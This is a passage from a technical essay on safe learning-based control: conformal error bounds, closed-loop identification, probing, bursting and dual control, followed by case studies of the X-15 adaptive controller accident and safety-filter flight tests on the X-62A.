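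The error region comes from a weighted form of conformal prediction. A recorded error at distance $d$ from the planned point has weight $\rho^d$, with $\rho$ no larger than 1, so nearby errors count more. The region is an ellipsoid. A learned network determines its shape, and the weighted errors determine its size. The region is finite only if enough recorded errors lie nearby. With the paper's settings of 15 planned steps and a total error probability of 10%, the weights must add up to at least 149. If $\rho = 0.5$ and all 4,250 points of a calibration set lie at the same distance from the planned point, the region becomes infinite when that distance exceeds 4.8 (own calculation).

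To extend the guarantee to new regions, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the distribution of model errors changes gradually with distance, which rules out a stop just beyond the data. They measure the change by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Taken literally, the assumption is hard to satisfy for the deterministic systems the paper studies, because the model error at a given state and input is a single value, and two different values have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are. The assumption is more plausible if the errors contain some randomness, such as measurement noise.

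The guarantee also weakens as the robot keeps replanning, because each executed step adds a probability of error. At 1/150 per step, the upper bound on the total probability of error reaches 100% after 150 steps, even if the error distribution doesn't change (own calculation).

The tests used a simulated car with four state variables and a simulated quadcopter with twelve. In one test, the training data began 1 metre outside the test area, and inside that area an additional effect steered the car towards an obstacle. The first prediction errors fell outside the predicted ellipsoid. Later errors fell inside it as the controller added new observations. This happened sooner when the original calibration set was smaller, because the new points then carried more weight. The car still reached its goal reliably, but the error bound was wrong when a guarantee matters most, at the start of the run,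 before the car had gathered data in the new region.

Two other tests compared the method with planning that ignored model error. A car that had to cross a gap between two training regions succeeded in all 10 runs with the ellipsoids, in 9 with error regions of a fixed round shape, and in 8 when the planner ignored model error. A quadcopter had to avoid a sphere surrounded by a 0.2-metre shell where an unmodeled effect pushed it downwards. It succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with the ellipsoids and in 4 of 10 without them. One of the two failures with the ellipsoids was numerical and caused no collision. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that preventing the other required error regions that grew faster. The results favour their method, but if the ellipsoids made no difference, a gap at least as large as the quadcopter's would still arise by chance about one time in six (own calculation).

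### Which assumption turns closeness into a guarantee

Three further assumptions can each prevent dangerous excursions by covering a different way in which closeness to past data fails. One is smoothness, which limits how much the model error can grow just outside the data and which the Lipschitz-based safe sets also assume. Smoothness doesn't protect against a mechanical stop, a valve or a contact unless the engineer already knows where they are.

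A bound on trajectory sensitivity limits how far a run under the new controller can depart from the run the old controller would have produced from the same initial state. It covers start-up transients because it applies to whole trajectories rather than a steady state. But the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the run, which makes it useless within a few time constants, so a plant that must operate for months needs a proof that trajectories converge.

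With a recovery controller, the engineer doesn't need to know what lies outside the data, provided that the monitor detects the excursion in time and the controller works from the state the system has reached by then. This is probably the most practical choice for data-conforming control, because the engineer already has the initial controller, which can serve as the recovery controller. But in the two-state system, the engineer wouldn't know that the initial controller can recover from $x_1 = 449$, because $x_1$ would rarely reach 10 in the first data set. The switch back therefore has to happen at states where the initial controller has already worked, and the disturbance must be too small to carry the system past those states in one step.

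An experiment could show how much protection closeness gives by itself if it varied danger independently of distance from the data, which the published simulations of data-conforming control don't do. Under the unscaled covariance penalty, doubling the spread of $x_2$ in the two-state system counts as much as narrowing that of $x_1$ from 3.03 to 2.98 (own calculation). Researchers could therefore construct pairs of redesigns that are equally far from the data and have similar control costs, with only one redesign in each pair moving towards a hidden nonlinearity. They would use both smooth nonlinearities and abrupt stops, begin some runs with a start-up, and test each redesign with and without a switch back to the initial controller. They would also keep the initial controller running for the same number of steps to measure how many violations occur without any redesign.

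If violations depend on distance from the data, the two redesigns in each pair should break the constraints about equally often. If they depend on model error, they should be concentrated in the redesign that approaches the nonlinearity, and a method that bounds the error should reject that redesign and accept the other. If the switch back removes most violations in both, the choice of distance measure matters less than the alarm. A thousand runs per condition would be enough to tell a violation rate of 5% from one of 1%, but even if none of those runs produced a violation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

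## Can a controller learn while it stays close to its data?

A controller that reproduced the old state-input distribution exactly would leave the same gaps in the data. To learn something new, the engineer has to vary the input, the controller or the operating range, and each of these changes moves the system away from the existing data.

### What feedback hides

Suppose a plant with one state, $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t + w_t$, runs under the feedback $u_t = -kx_t$ with no probing signal. The state then follows $x_{t+1} = (a-bk)x_t + w_t$, so even an endless record determines only $a - bk$. With $k = 0.8$, this value is 0.5 both for a plant with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$ and for one with $a = 1.3$ and $b = 1.0$, so their data look the same. If the engineer triples the gain to 2.4, the first plant settles faster, with a factor of −0.3 per step, but the second diverges, with a factor of −1.1.

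Werner and Peherstorfer (2025), in *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference*, state the general rule that data from a single fixed linear controller can't identify a linear plant, but they prove that such data can be enough to stabilise it. In the example, the state halves at every step on average, so the engineer can justify keeping the present gain of 0.8, which stabilises every plant that fits the data, but can't justify changing it.

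Running the plant with a second gain separates $a$ from $b$ because it gives a second combination of the two, but a small change of gain gives very little information. For the first plant, with noise of standard deviation 1, an experiment split between gains of 0.8 and 0.88 would need nearly 50,000 samples to estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.1. With a probing signal of standard deviation 0.5, 400 samples would be enough (own calculations). The windsurfer method avoids this problem by varying the reference during each experiment.

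Some controllers make probing unnecessary. If the input also depends on earlier states, the present state alone no longer determines it, and the plant's noise provides the variation that probing would otherwise add. In *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) prove that a controller of high enough order, or a long enough delay, makes a linear plant identifiable even with a constant reference and no probing.

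### The price of gentle probing

With a probing signal $v_t$ added to the feedback, the standard error of the estimate of $b$ is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_v\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the process noise and the probing signal, and $N$ is the number of samples. Only the probing part of the input counts, because the rest follows the state exactly. The formula matches the Bayesian update in Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. With one unknown parameter, each measurement adds the squared input divided by the noise variance to the precision of the estimate, which is one over its variance.

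Halving the probing signal therefore requires four times as many samples for the same accuracy. In the two-state system, the first 500 samples give the input coefficient of 0.1 a standard error of 0.02. With half the probing signal, reaching that standard error would take 2,000 samples. The full signal raises the variance of $x_2$ by only about 5% (own calculations).

The omitted quadratic term takes much more data to learn. The error in its coefficient is inversely proportional to the square of the spread of $x_2$, which a data-conforming penalty limits. Halving that spread requires sixteen times as many samples to reach the same error (own calculation).

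Hu and colleagues look for the most informative probing signal that keeps the resulting change in the output within set limits. At each step, their method updates the model, predicts how far earlier probing will still move the output, and chooses a probing value that keeps the total change within the limits. If no value does, it stops probing until the effect of the earlier values has died away. The prediction relies on the model that the experiment is meant to improve, so the limits are least reliable at the start.

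A known probing signal also helps correct a bias. If the controller uses past outputs, its input can be correlated with the process noise, so a naive fit may attribute an effect of the noise to the input. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) removes this bias by using only the variation that comes from the probing signal.

### Bursting

Data with too little variation can be dangerous. An adaptive controller may run quietly for a long time, briefly become unstable, and then recover, a pattern called bursting. During the quiet period, the signals are so small that even a badly wrong parameter estimate causes little error, and a small disturbance can change the estimates a lot. When the reference changes, the signals grow and the mistuned controller's error jumps. The larger signals also contain enough information to correct the estimates,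 after which the cycle can start again.

Bursting can occur even if the model omits no dynamics, unlike the instability in Rohrs's loop. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) simulated a plant that integrates its input, with a controller that adapts one gain on the reference and one on the output. The correct output gain was −1. For 85 time units the reference was small, and a disturbance opposed the output at five times its size, up to a limit of 0.5. This acted like strong damping, so the algorithm compensated by moving the output gain towards +4. Then the disturbance stopped and the reference rose to 1. With a gain of +4, deviations double every 0.17 time units (own calculation) until the algorithm corrects the gain. A burst occurred right after every such switch.

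A smaller disturbance would have lengthened the quiet period before the bursts without making the bursts smaller. Tsakalis proves for a broad class of algorithms that the worst-case error depends on the range of parameter values the algorithm allows, not on whether the disturbance vanishes. He designed the disturbance to mislead the algorithm, so the simulation shows that bursting can happen but not how often it does.

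One remedy is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is below a threshold. It greatly reduced the bursts in the simulation, but left errors of almost 2 when the reference was large. Another method tracks every parameter value consistent with the whole record and confines the estimates to that set. After the first cycles, this prevented most of the drift. A run that started with the large reference had no large early burst, but its final set of possible values was much bigger, because the burst, like Kosut's falls, had supplied information that narrowed the set.

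Keeping the controller fixed during each experiment avoids the continuous drift, but redesigning it from data with too little variation can still lead to the same mistake in one step.

### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed dual control, in which every input both controls the plant and gathers information about it. An optimal dual controller minimises the expected cost over the whole future, taking into account how what it learns will improve later control. It probes only when that expected improvement outweighs the disturbance, so in principle it needs no separate rule for how much to explore.

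The best input is hard to compute because it depends on what the controller already knows as well as on the state. Dynamic programming, the standard method, works backwards in time and needs the optimal cost for every possible state of knowledge. The linear model of the two-state system has six unknown entries, and a Gaussian belief about them generally requires 27 numbers (6 means and 21 variances and covariances). With ten grid values for each number, the computer would have to consider $10^{27}$ beliefs, before counting the states of the plant (own calculation).

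Even very small versions of this problem are hard to solve. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) studies a single unknown parameter and describes direct optimisation over all policies as intractable, because the information available to the controller keeps growing. The paper replaces this growing history with a belief described by two numbers. Wang and colleagues allow several unknown parameters but no plant dynamics, so each output depends only on the present input. They replace the Gaussian randomness with a simpler distribution and prove that standard algorithms converge to the optimal cost of the simplified problem. How close this solution is to that of the original problem remains an open question.

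*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit solution to a narrower problem, in which the designer knows $A$ and there is one input, whose effect $B$ is uncertain within bounds. Rantzer concentrates on $B$ because, unlike $A$, it can't be studied without applying an input. The controller is designed for the worst disturbance and the worst $B$. It adds randomness to the input when the data are insufficient, and otherwise uses certainty equivalence. Rantzer's earlier *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit solution for systems with as many inputs as states.

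Rantzer simulates an unstable two-state plant for which the designer doesn't even know the sign of the input's effect. No fixed linear controller can stabilise such a plant for both signs. The dual controller does nothing for the first three steps, because exploration isn't yet worthwhile. It then randomises the input for one step and quickly learns the input matrix $B$. The paper's theorem bounds the expected total cost relative to the total size of the disturbances, but does not guarantee that the state stays within limits at every step.

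Dual control also assigns value only to information about uncertainties that its model includes. With a linear model of the two-state system, even the exact optimal controller would assign no value to testing for the term $x_2^2/9$.

### How fast to widen the range

Since engineers can rarely compute the ideal trade-off, they have to choose how much each experiment may widen the range. Widening it tenfold takes 13 experiments at 20% each, or 6 at 50%. The slower pace gives them more chances to notice a new effect before it becomes dangerous.

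In the two-state system, the spread of $x_2$ is 0.33 under the initial controller and 0.65 under the redesign that usually fails. Suppose each experiment lasts 2,000 steps and the engineer fits a quadratic term to the new data. The table shows how many experiments are completed before the spread exceeds 0.65, and how clearly the quadratic term would appear in the data from the last of them.

| Own arithmetic: growth per experiment | Experiments for a tenfold range | Experiments before the spread exceeds 0.65 | True coefficient, in standard errors |
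|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 13 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 | none |

When each experiment widens the range by 20%, the evidence builds up over three experiments. At 50%, only one experiment gives a result of 2.7 standard errors, which an engineer testing several possible terms might dismiss as chance, and the next experiment raises the spread to 0.74. Doubling the range each time skips the informative region.

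### Choosing the next step

Ramadan and colleagues propose lowering the penalty weight in steps, which is easy to do, but the size of a reduction can be a poor guide to how much the spread of states will grow. In their first simulation, lowering the weight from 1,000 to 100 widens the spread of $x_2$ by about an eighth, as does lowering it from 100 to 20. Lowering it from 20 to 0 widens the spread by 30%, and most runs then fail. It would be better to choose the permitted growth in spread first and then search for the weight that produces it, much as guided policy search does with its limit on KL divergence.

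A falling weight also doesn't depend on how informative the next experiment would be. SafeOpt takes this into account by testing the most uncertain of the useful settings in its certified set. *Localized active learning of Gaussian process state space models* (Capone, Noske and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to states and inputs. The engineer chooses a region where the model should be accurate. The algorithm then finds the point where a measurement would be most informative about that region, and uses predictive control to steer towards it.

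In all four simulated systems tested, with 50 runs each, the method produced a more accurate model of the chosen region than a strategy that seeks the greatest uncertainty anywhere. In one system with an unbounded state space, the other strategy led the system away from the region and hadn't improved the model there after 400 steps. Exploration can therefore be both local and informative. But the algorithm limits only the inputs, and it plans with the model's mean prediction, so the system may leave the region on its way to an informative point. A safe version would need a separate limit on the states.

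A third possibility is to let the prediction error set the size of the step. A large error is a reason to take a smaller step for safety, but it is also a reason to explore where the error is large, in order to learn. *Variance-Based Exploration for Learning Model Predictive Control* (Seel, Bemporad and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach. Its predictive controller has adjustable parameters, such as the target state in its objective. After each batch of steps, the algorithm estimates where the predicted long-run cost disagrees most with the observed cost. It then moves the parameters a limited amount in the direction that increases the disagreement, and adds some random variation.

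On a simulated linear system, this directed exploration performed best during learning of the three methods tested. Random noise on the inputs performed much worse during learning but led to the best final controller. On a pendulum balanced on a cart, input noise had little effect. Directed exploration performed about as well in the end as random changes to the parameters, and better during learning. These averages come from only five simulations per method for the linear system and three for the pendulum, but the first result suggests that the method that performs best during learning doesn't necessarily produce the best final controller.

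A rule that limits exploration by overall prediction error has a different weakness, because it would keep allowing larger steps right up to a runaway. At a spread of 0.50, the omitted quadratic term raises the mean squared one-step error in $x_1$ by about 0.4%, while chance alone changes that error by about 3% over 2,000 samples. Even at 0.65, the increase is only 1.1% (own calculations).

### Stabilising a system while sampling it

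The conflict between caution and learning is weaker if the engineer only needs to hold the system where it already is. Werner and Peherstorfer's method can do this with far fewer samples than there are state variables. It starts near an unstable equilibrium with a random input. After each sample, it looks for a controller that stabilises every linear model consistent with the data, considering only the directions in which the state has moved so far. That controller supplies the next input. If the state then moves in a new direction, the method adds that direction and repeats the calculation. The system stays near the equilibrium, where a linear model is accurate.

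In simulations of five systems, they compared it with the same design method applied to data from random inputs. Each query gives the system's next state for one state and input.

| Simulated system | State variables | Queries, adaptive sampling | Queries, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating machine tool | 4,489 | 14 | 22–24 |
| Brazilian power network under heavy load | 7,135 | 20 | no success within 300 |
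| Chemical reactor | 3,998 | 8 | 12 |
| Growing crystal clusters | 4,000 | 16 | 30–70 |
| Flow behind an obstacle | 6,618 | 10 | 120–250 |

In these systems, staying close to the equilibrium made the data more useful, because random inputs let the instability grow until the samples were uninformative. The savings may be smaller on a real plant. The theory assumes exact data, and a few noisy samples would leave many more models to stabilise. When the calculation fails, the method can also query the system at chosen states. A simulator can start from those states immediately, but an engineer would first have to drive a real plant to them.

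The result is a controller that locally stabilises a known equilibrium. The engineer still has to move the system into new states to find out whether a different operating point would be better.

### When slow expansion fails

A cautious schedule of experiments may never reach states far from its original data. If the first experiment widens the range by 20%, the next by 10%, and each later one by half the previous percentage, the range never grows by more than 46% in total, however many experiments follow (own calculation). A rule that accepts only immediate improvements can also stop too early if performance gets worse before it gets better. For example, a reactor might run well at low and high temperatures but poorly in between.

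The plant may also change during the experiments. Suppose that the input coefficient in the two-state system drifts by 1% of its original value every 1,000 steps. It then changes by 26% over thirteen experiments of 2,000 steps, compared with 12% over six. Drift also makes it harder to compensate for a weaker probing signal by collecting more samples, because old samples go out of date. With the original signal, the error is smallest, at 6%, when the estimate uses about the last 7,400 samples. Halving the signal raises the smallest achievable error to 10%, however long the engineer collects data (own calculations).

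Without enough variation in the data, the engineer may not notice that the plant has changed. Tsakalis describes such an estimator as "blind" to parameter drift, and neither of his remedies for bursting guarantees small errors when the plant is changing. A plant that drifts therefore needs some probing even if the engineer doesn't want to expand its range.

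## What practice on real plants shows

An aircraft that leaves the atmosphere and returns is an extreme case of a plant that drifts. Its control surfaces exert a force proportional to dynamic pressure, which depends on air density and the square of the speed. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, flew at dynamic pressures from near zero to about 1,889 pounds per square foot, and its average flight lasted about 12 minutes. A gain that suits thin air is far too high in dense air. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* traces adaptive control to this problem, since constant gains can confine an aircraft to a small flight envelope, the aviation term for an operating envelope.

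Test pilots usually widen a flight envelope from the middle outwards. They fly a test point at moderate speed and altitude, compare the measured response with the predicted one, and go on to the next point only if the two agree. This works best if the controller stays the same between points, but on one of the three X-15 aircraft the controller changed during the flight.

### A controller that sought its own stability limit

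The third aircraft, X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple model turned this command into the desired rate, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly.

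The gain rose automatically until the loop began to oscillate at the verge of instability. A circuit measured the oscillation and lowered the gain whenever the amplitude passed a preset level. For the plant $1/(s+1)$ with two omitted fast poles, the same rule would hold the gain near 34, where the stability margin is zero. The method was attractive because engineers could design a satisfactory controller without accurate aerodynamic data. But if the control surfaces became twice as effective before the gain could fall, the loop would have twice its maximum stable gain.

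Engineers tested early adaptive flight controllers in stages, although nobody had a stability proof. In a 2018 lecture, Åström called this period of flight control the brave era: "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!" That description fits the theory better than the testing. The Air Force first flew adaptive controllers on F-94 and F-101 jets. Engineers then tried a prototype of the X-15 system on a ground simulator and an F-101. The first X-15 flight with the system was in December 1961 and began a series of seven acceptance flights. Engineers had corrected every known or suspected deficiency before the fifth. Nine pilots then made 58 more flights, up to 354,200 feet.

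The aircraft also had several fallbacks. Each axis had two adaptive channels, either of which could control it alone. Fixed-gain channels ran alongside them, so a usable gain would remain if an adaptive channel failed, and the pilot kept the original mechanical link to the control surfaces.

### Faults that small signals didn't reveal

Each stage of testing exposed faults that the previous stage had missed:

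| Stage | Fault | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with real control hardware | Slack in the linkage let the gain drift too high, and the pilot's controls shook | Engineers slowed the servos and made the gain fall faster |
| Simulator with real control hardware | Sharp stick movements lowered the gain and briefly disengaged the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air | Engineers filtered the signal that sets the gain |
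| Flight of an X-15 with the basic stability system | The tail resonated, although that system had much lower gains | Engineers added a filter and lowered both the maximum and the minimum adaptive gain |
| Flights of X-15-3 | The aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights | The same problem occurred on the aircraft's last flight |

The slack caused trouble because the controller's movements had no effect on the aircraft until they were large enough to take up the slack. At high altitude the control surfaces did almost nothing, so the gain rose to its maximum. The surfaces became effective again on the way down, but the slack absorbed small oscillations, so the gain stayed too high. When a larger disturbance took up the slack, the loop closed with too much gain. As in bursting, a quiet period had left the controller badly tuned without any sign of it. The F-101 had much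 less slack, so its flights had given little warning of the problem.

The losses of roll control had a related cause. The control surfaces could turn no faster than 26 degrees per second, so they could follow a sine wave with an amplitude of up to about 4 degrees at one oscillation per second, but only 1.4 degrees at three (own calculations). Larger commands made the surfaces lag, which could destabilise a loop that was stable for small signals. On the X-15 the same two surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a pitch command that used their full speed left none for roll.

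NASA reports that a "rather modest" pitch command, combined with some roll, started one of these incidents. The pitch gain was already at its maximum, far above the critical value. The large, slow signals then saturated the electronics and masked the faster oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain stayed too high.

Pilots rated X-15-3, which adapted its gains constantly, clearly better than the two aircraft with fixed gains when dynamic pressure was low, especially at the start of re-entry. They rated the aircraft similarly in most other phases. With fixed gains, damping varied with speed and altitude, but pilots didn't mind as long as oscillations died out quickly.

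### The last flight of X-15-3

Major Michael Adams piloted the 65th flight of X-15-3 on 15 November 1967. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence of events to the second. The table gives their clock times as minutes and seconds after launch.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | A motor in a wing-tip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
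| 1:21 | Adams reports that the computer and instrument warning lights are on |
| 2:21 | He reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:44 | Ground control tells him that he has passed the top of his arc |
| 2:58 | He switches to direct control of the steering rockets but leaves the adaptive system engaged |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
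| 4:30 | The adaptive system starts to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The oscillation at 4:30 was a limit cycle, which sustains itself at a fixed amplitude. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to enter limit cycles at or near maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that this one produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that it probably wouldn't have happened if Adams had disengaged the adaptive system when he changed controls. NASA's 1971 account puts more weight on the loss of damping, which let the motions left over from the spin continue until they exceeded the aircraft's structural limits. Both accounts treat the adaptive system as a direct cause of the break-up.

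Explanations of the spin differ. The accident board judged that Adams had confused the roll and yaw indications and turned the aircraft sideways, possibly because of vertigo. Barshi and colleagues agree that he probably misread a display that had two modes, one of which pilots used only occasionally. But they consider spatial disorientation speculative and found no evidence that it affected his flying during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. They argue that the arcing started the accident by leaving him without reliable control and disabling his main source of reliable information. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise argue that failures of power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

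A third explanation involves the control surfaces. In the 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top and spun, and its adaptive gain showed limit cycles. A modern adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof and an explicit limit on surface movement, recovered from the same failure. Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such controllers every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

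That conclusion goes beyond the simulation, which shows that an 80% loss is enough to produce a similar accident but not that such a loss occurred. Adams recovered from his spin, but the simulated aircraft never did. The planned rocking of the wings also stayed normal in the simulation, while on the real flight it was excessive. Dydek and colleagues describe a limit on how far the control surfaces can turn but none on how fast, and the speed limit sustained the real aircraft's final oscillation. A better controller might have prevented the break-up, but it couldn't have corrected a misread display or stopped the arcing.

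The flight is also relevant to stopping rules. Ground control had two and a half minutes between Adams's first report of warning lights and his report of the spin. The telemetry had become erratic, its altitude and speed did not match radar, and a controller had noticed unusually large servo movements. The flight controller nevertheless continued with the planned experiments and told Adams that he was looking "real good". Barshi and colleagues believe that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the clear signs of malfunction. This is plausible, but an abort would have helped less the later it came. While the rocket was burning, an abort could have reduced the peak altitude. Afterwards the aircraft had to complete its arc, and ground control could only cancel the experiments so that the pilot could concentrate on flying.

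### From the X-15 to the Space Launch System

After the accident, NASA installed an attitude display in the control room, and the accident board recommended screening pilots for susceptibility to vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports eight successful X-15 flights after the crash. Those flights can't show whether the changes would have made the MH-96 safe, because the only aircraft that carried it had been lost in the crash.

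According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, the agency's heavy rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15. VanZwieten (2017) reports that the controller made the rocket significantly more robust in test cases without reducing performance under design conditions. A conventional controller handles routine flight, and adaptation helps when conditions differ from those the rocket was designed for.

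NASA tested prototype software on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion. Engineers first measured how the jet's body bends in flight, then added a filter meant to push that bending towards large oscillations. They provoked the kind of failure that had destroyed X-15-3, but on a well-understood aircraft with a pilot on board. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) still described the 1967 loss as the only fatal aerospace accident to a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control. How reassuring that is depends on how many such vehicles have flown.

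### Adaptive control where failure costs less

Industrial plants adopted adaptive control with far less trouble. Åström describes a 1973 experiment on an ore crusher in Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The controller was a self-tuning regulator, which updates a fitted linear model at every sample and immediately uses it as if it were exact. It sampled every 20 seconds, and the researchers supervised it by telephone from Lund, 1,400 kilometres away, through a home-made modem. The crusher's power rose 18%, from 170 to 200 kilowatts.

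Better regulation can raise average power without making large excursions more frequent. Operators keep the average below the machine's limit to leave room for fluctuations, so they can raise it when the fluctuations shrink. Suppose the limit is 230 kilowatts and operators want the average to stay three standard deviations below it. With a standard deviation of 20 kilowatts, they can run at an average of 170. If better regulation reduces the standard deviation to 10, they can raise the average to 200 (own illustration). The new distribution is narrower than the old one and centred 30 kilowatts higher. A penalty on any change in the distribution would discourage both the harmless narrowing and the useful shift.

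A method that Åström helped to develop shows how an engineer can find the stability limit without operating there. A relay auto-tuner briefly replaces the controller with a switch that applies a fixed positive or negative input, depending on the sign of the error. This makes the plant oscillate. If the input switches between $+d$ and $-d$ and the output oscillates with amplitude $a$, the critical gain is approximately

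$$K_c = \frac{4d}{\pi a}.$$

For the first-order plant with two fast poles, switching the input between +1 and −1 would make the output oscillate with an amplitude of only about 0.037, which correctly gives a critical gain of 34 (own calculation). The tuner then chooses a much lower fixed gain and ends the experiment.

The MH-96 also searched for the critical gain, but it was designed to stay there for the whole flight. In relay auto-tuning, the relay limits the input during the test, and the engineer can check the result before using the new controller. According to Åström, more than 100,000 controllers have relay auto-tuning. For a plant that changes slowly, a short, bounded test, repeated when necessary, is usually the better choice. It wouldn't have been enough for the X-15 during re-entry, when the critical gain changed within seconds.

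### Learned controllers on the X-62A

In the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, eight companies entered learned dogfighting programs in a simulated tournament. The best program beat an expert human pilot in 2020. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that a learned program later controlled a real aircraft, the X-62A, on several flights against simulated opponents. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified F-16 that can imitate the dynamics of other aircraft and run experimental flight software.

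Simulated opponents made these flights much safer because a mistake in judging the opponent's position couldn't cause a collision. The program still had to handle a real aircraft's engine, aerodynamics and delays. Developers can therefore test a learned controller's flying separately from its combat tactics.

Other restrictions come from the test organisation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned test of a neural-network controller on either the X-62A or a Learjet. Both aircraft confine experiments to part of their full flight envelope. A human pilot flies the aircraft to the test range and back. The test team plans and simulates every scenario before the flight, and tells the ground station about each phase.

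Safety results from a simulator also depend on the data used to build it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a model of the X-62A that joins many linear models, each fitted to flight-test data at one flight condition. The simulated aircraft started out flying towards another aircraft, with a safety filter supervising a neural network that had learned to hold altitude, heading and speed. Flight data support the model only near conditions that test pilots have already flown. A learned controller could look safe in the simulator because its manoeuvres fall between those conditions, where the model interpolates.

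Development is also getting faster. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team that trained a new type of neural network and flew it on the X-62A in six months, whereas training in DARPA's programme could take years. The paper also describes the aircraft as too expensive and time-consuming to serve as the test bed for more than a thousand planned autonomous aircraft. Another programme plans to use operational F-16s.

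These flights are good evidence that a test team can put a learned controller on a real aircraft step by step. They are weaker evidence about exploring an unknown plant because, although the controller was new, engineers had decades of data on the F-16 and knew where its dangerous regions were. A company with a new chemical reactor may not have that data or know which operating conditions are dangerous.

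### Fourteen tests of a safety filter

The most detailed recent account is *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which reports 14 test points over five flights of the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, separately and in combination, and a safety filter called Guardrails adjusted the commands. An earlier version of the filter had stopped a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it reached a virtual wall.

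The fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees. From the current state, Guardrails predicts what would happen if this turn began immediately, and calculates the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way. It then applies

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}.$$

If $\beta$ is set so that the backup has half the authority at a margin of 100 feet, the backup has one eighth at 300 feet and full authority at zero. The pilot therefore feels a gradual correction instead of a sudden takeover.

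Predicting the whole manoeuvre matters because altitude alone doesn't determine the danger. If an aircraft is climbing at 20 degrees and 200 metres per second, and may reduce its load factor to 0.2 g to level off, it gains another 1,050 feet before it stops climbing. An unmodeled delay of half a second would add about 110 feet (own calculations). An aircraft heading straight for a boundary at that speed needs at least 2.4 kilometres to turn away at a 60-degree bank (own calculation).

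Singletary and colleagues tested constraints of increasing difficulty, starting with a load factor that had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested much more than 4 g, Guardrails never commanded more than the limit, but the measured load factor exceeded it by fractions of a g. In the next test, the aircraft started just below 21,000 feet and had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to push through the ceiling and then the floor, but the aircraft stayed inside both limits.

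The overshoot in the first test matters more than the 100% success rate that the paper reports. The paper models the load factor as a first-order lag, which can't overshoot a limited command, so the constraint always holds in the model. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to actuator delay, but a first-order lag alone would produce a delay without an overshoot, so the aircraft must have had faster dynamics that the model left out. The overshoot did no harm because the test limit of 4 g was well below what an F-16 can withstand, but the same small error would have mattered if the engineers had set the limit at the aircraft's structural strength.

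This test also provides little evidence about the blending method, because a simple cap on the command enforced the limit. The altitude test is better evidence because the filter had to act before the aircraft reached the boundary, using a model that ignores wind, treats the aircraft as a point, and assumes its nose always faces the direction of travel.

The pilot was trying to break the limits, so in one respect these tests were harder than flights with a well-behaved learned controller. But a pilot can't reproduce every failure of a neural network, such as commands that switch rapidly between extremes. The filter's theorem covers any command that varies continuously with the state, but it assumes an exact model, and rapid switching would excite the fast dynamics that this model leaves out.

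### Precautions that came together

In all these flight programmes, engineers built up from simulation, kept a fallback and had people watching. A good safety record therefore can't show which precaution contributed most to safety. Flying the same X-62A tests with the filter but without the restricted envelope, or the reverse, would separate the effects of those two, but test organisations have good reasons not to do this with a crewed aircraft.

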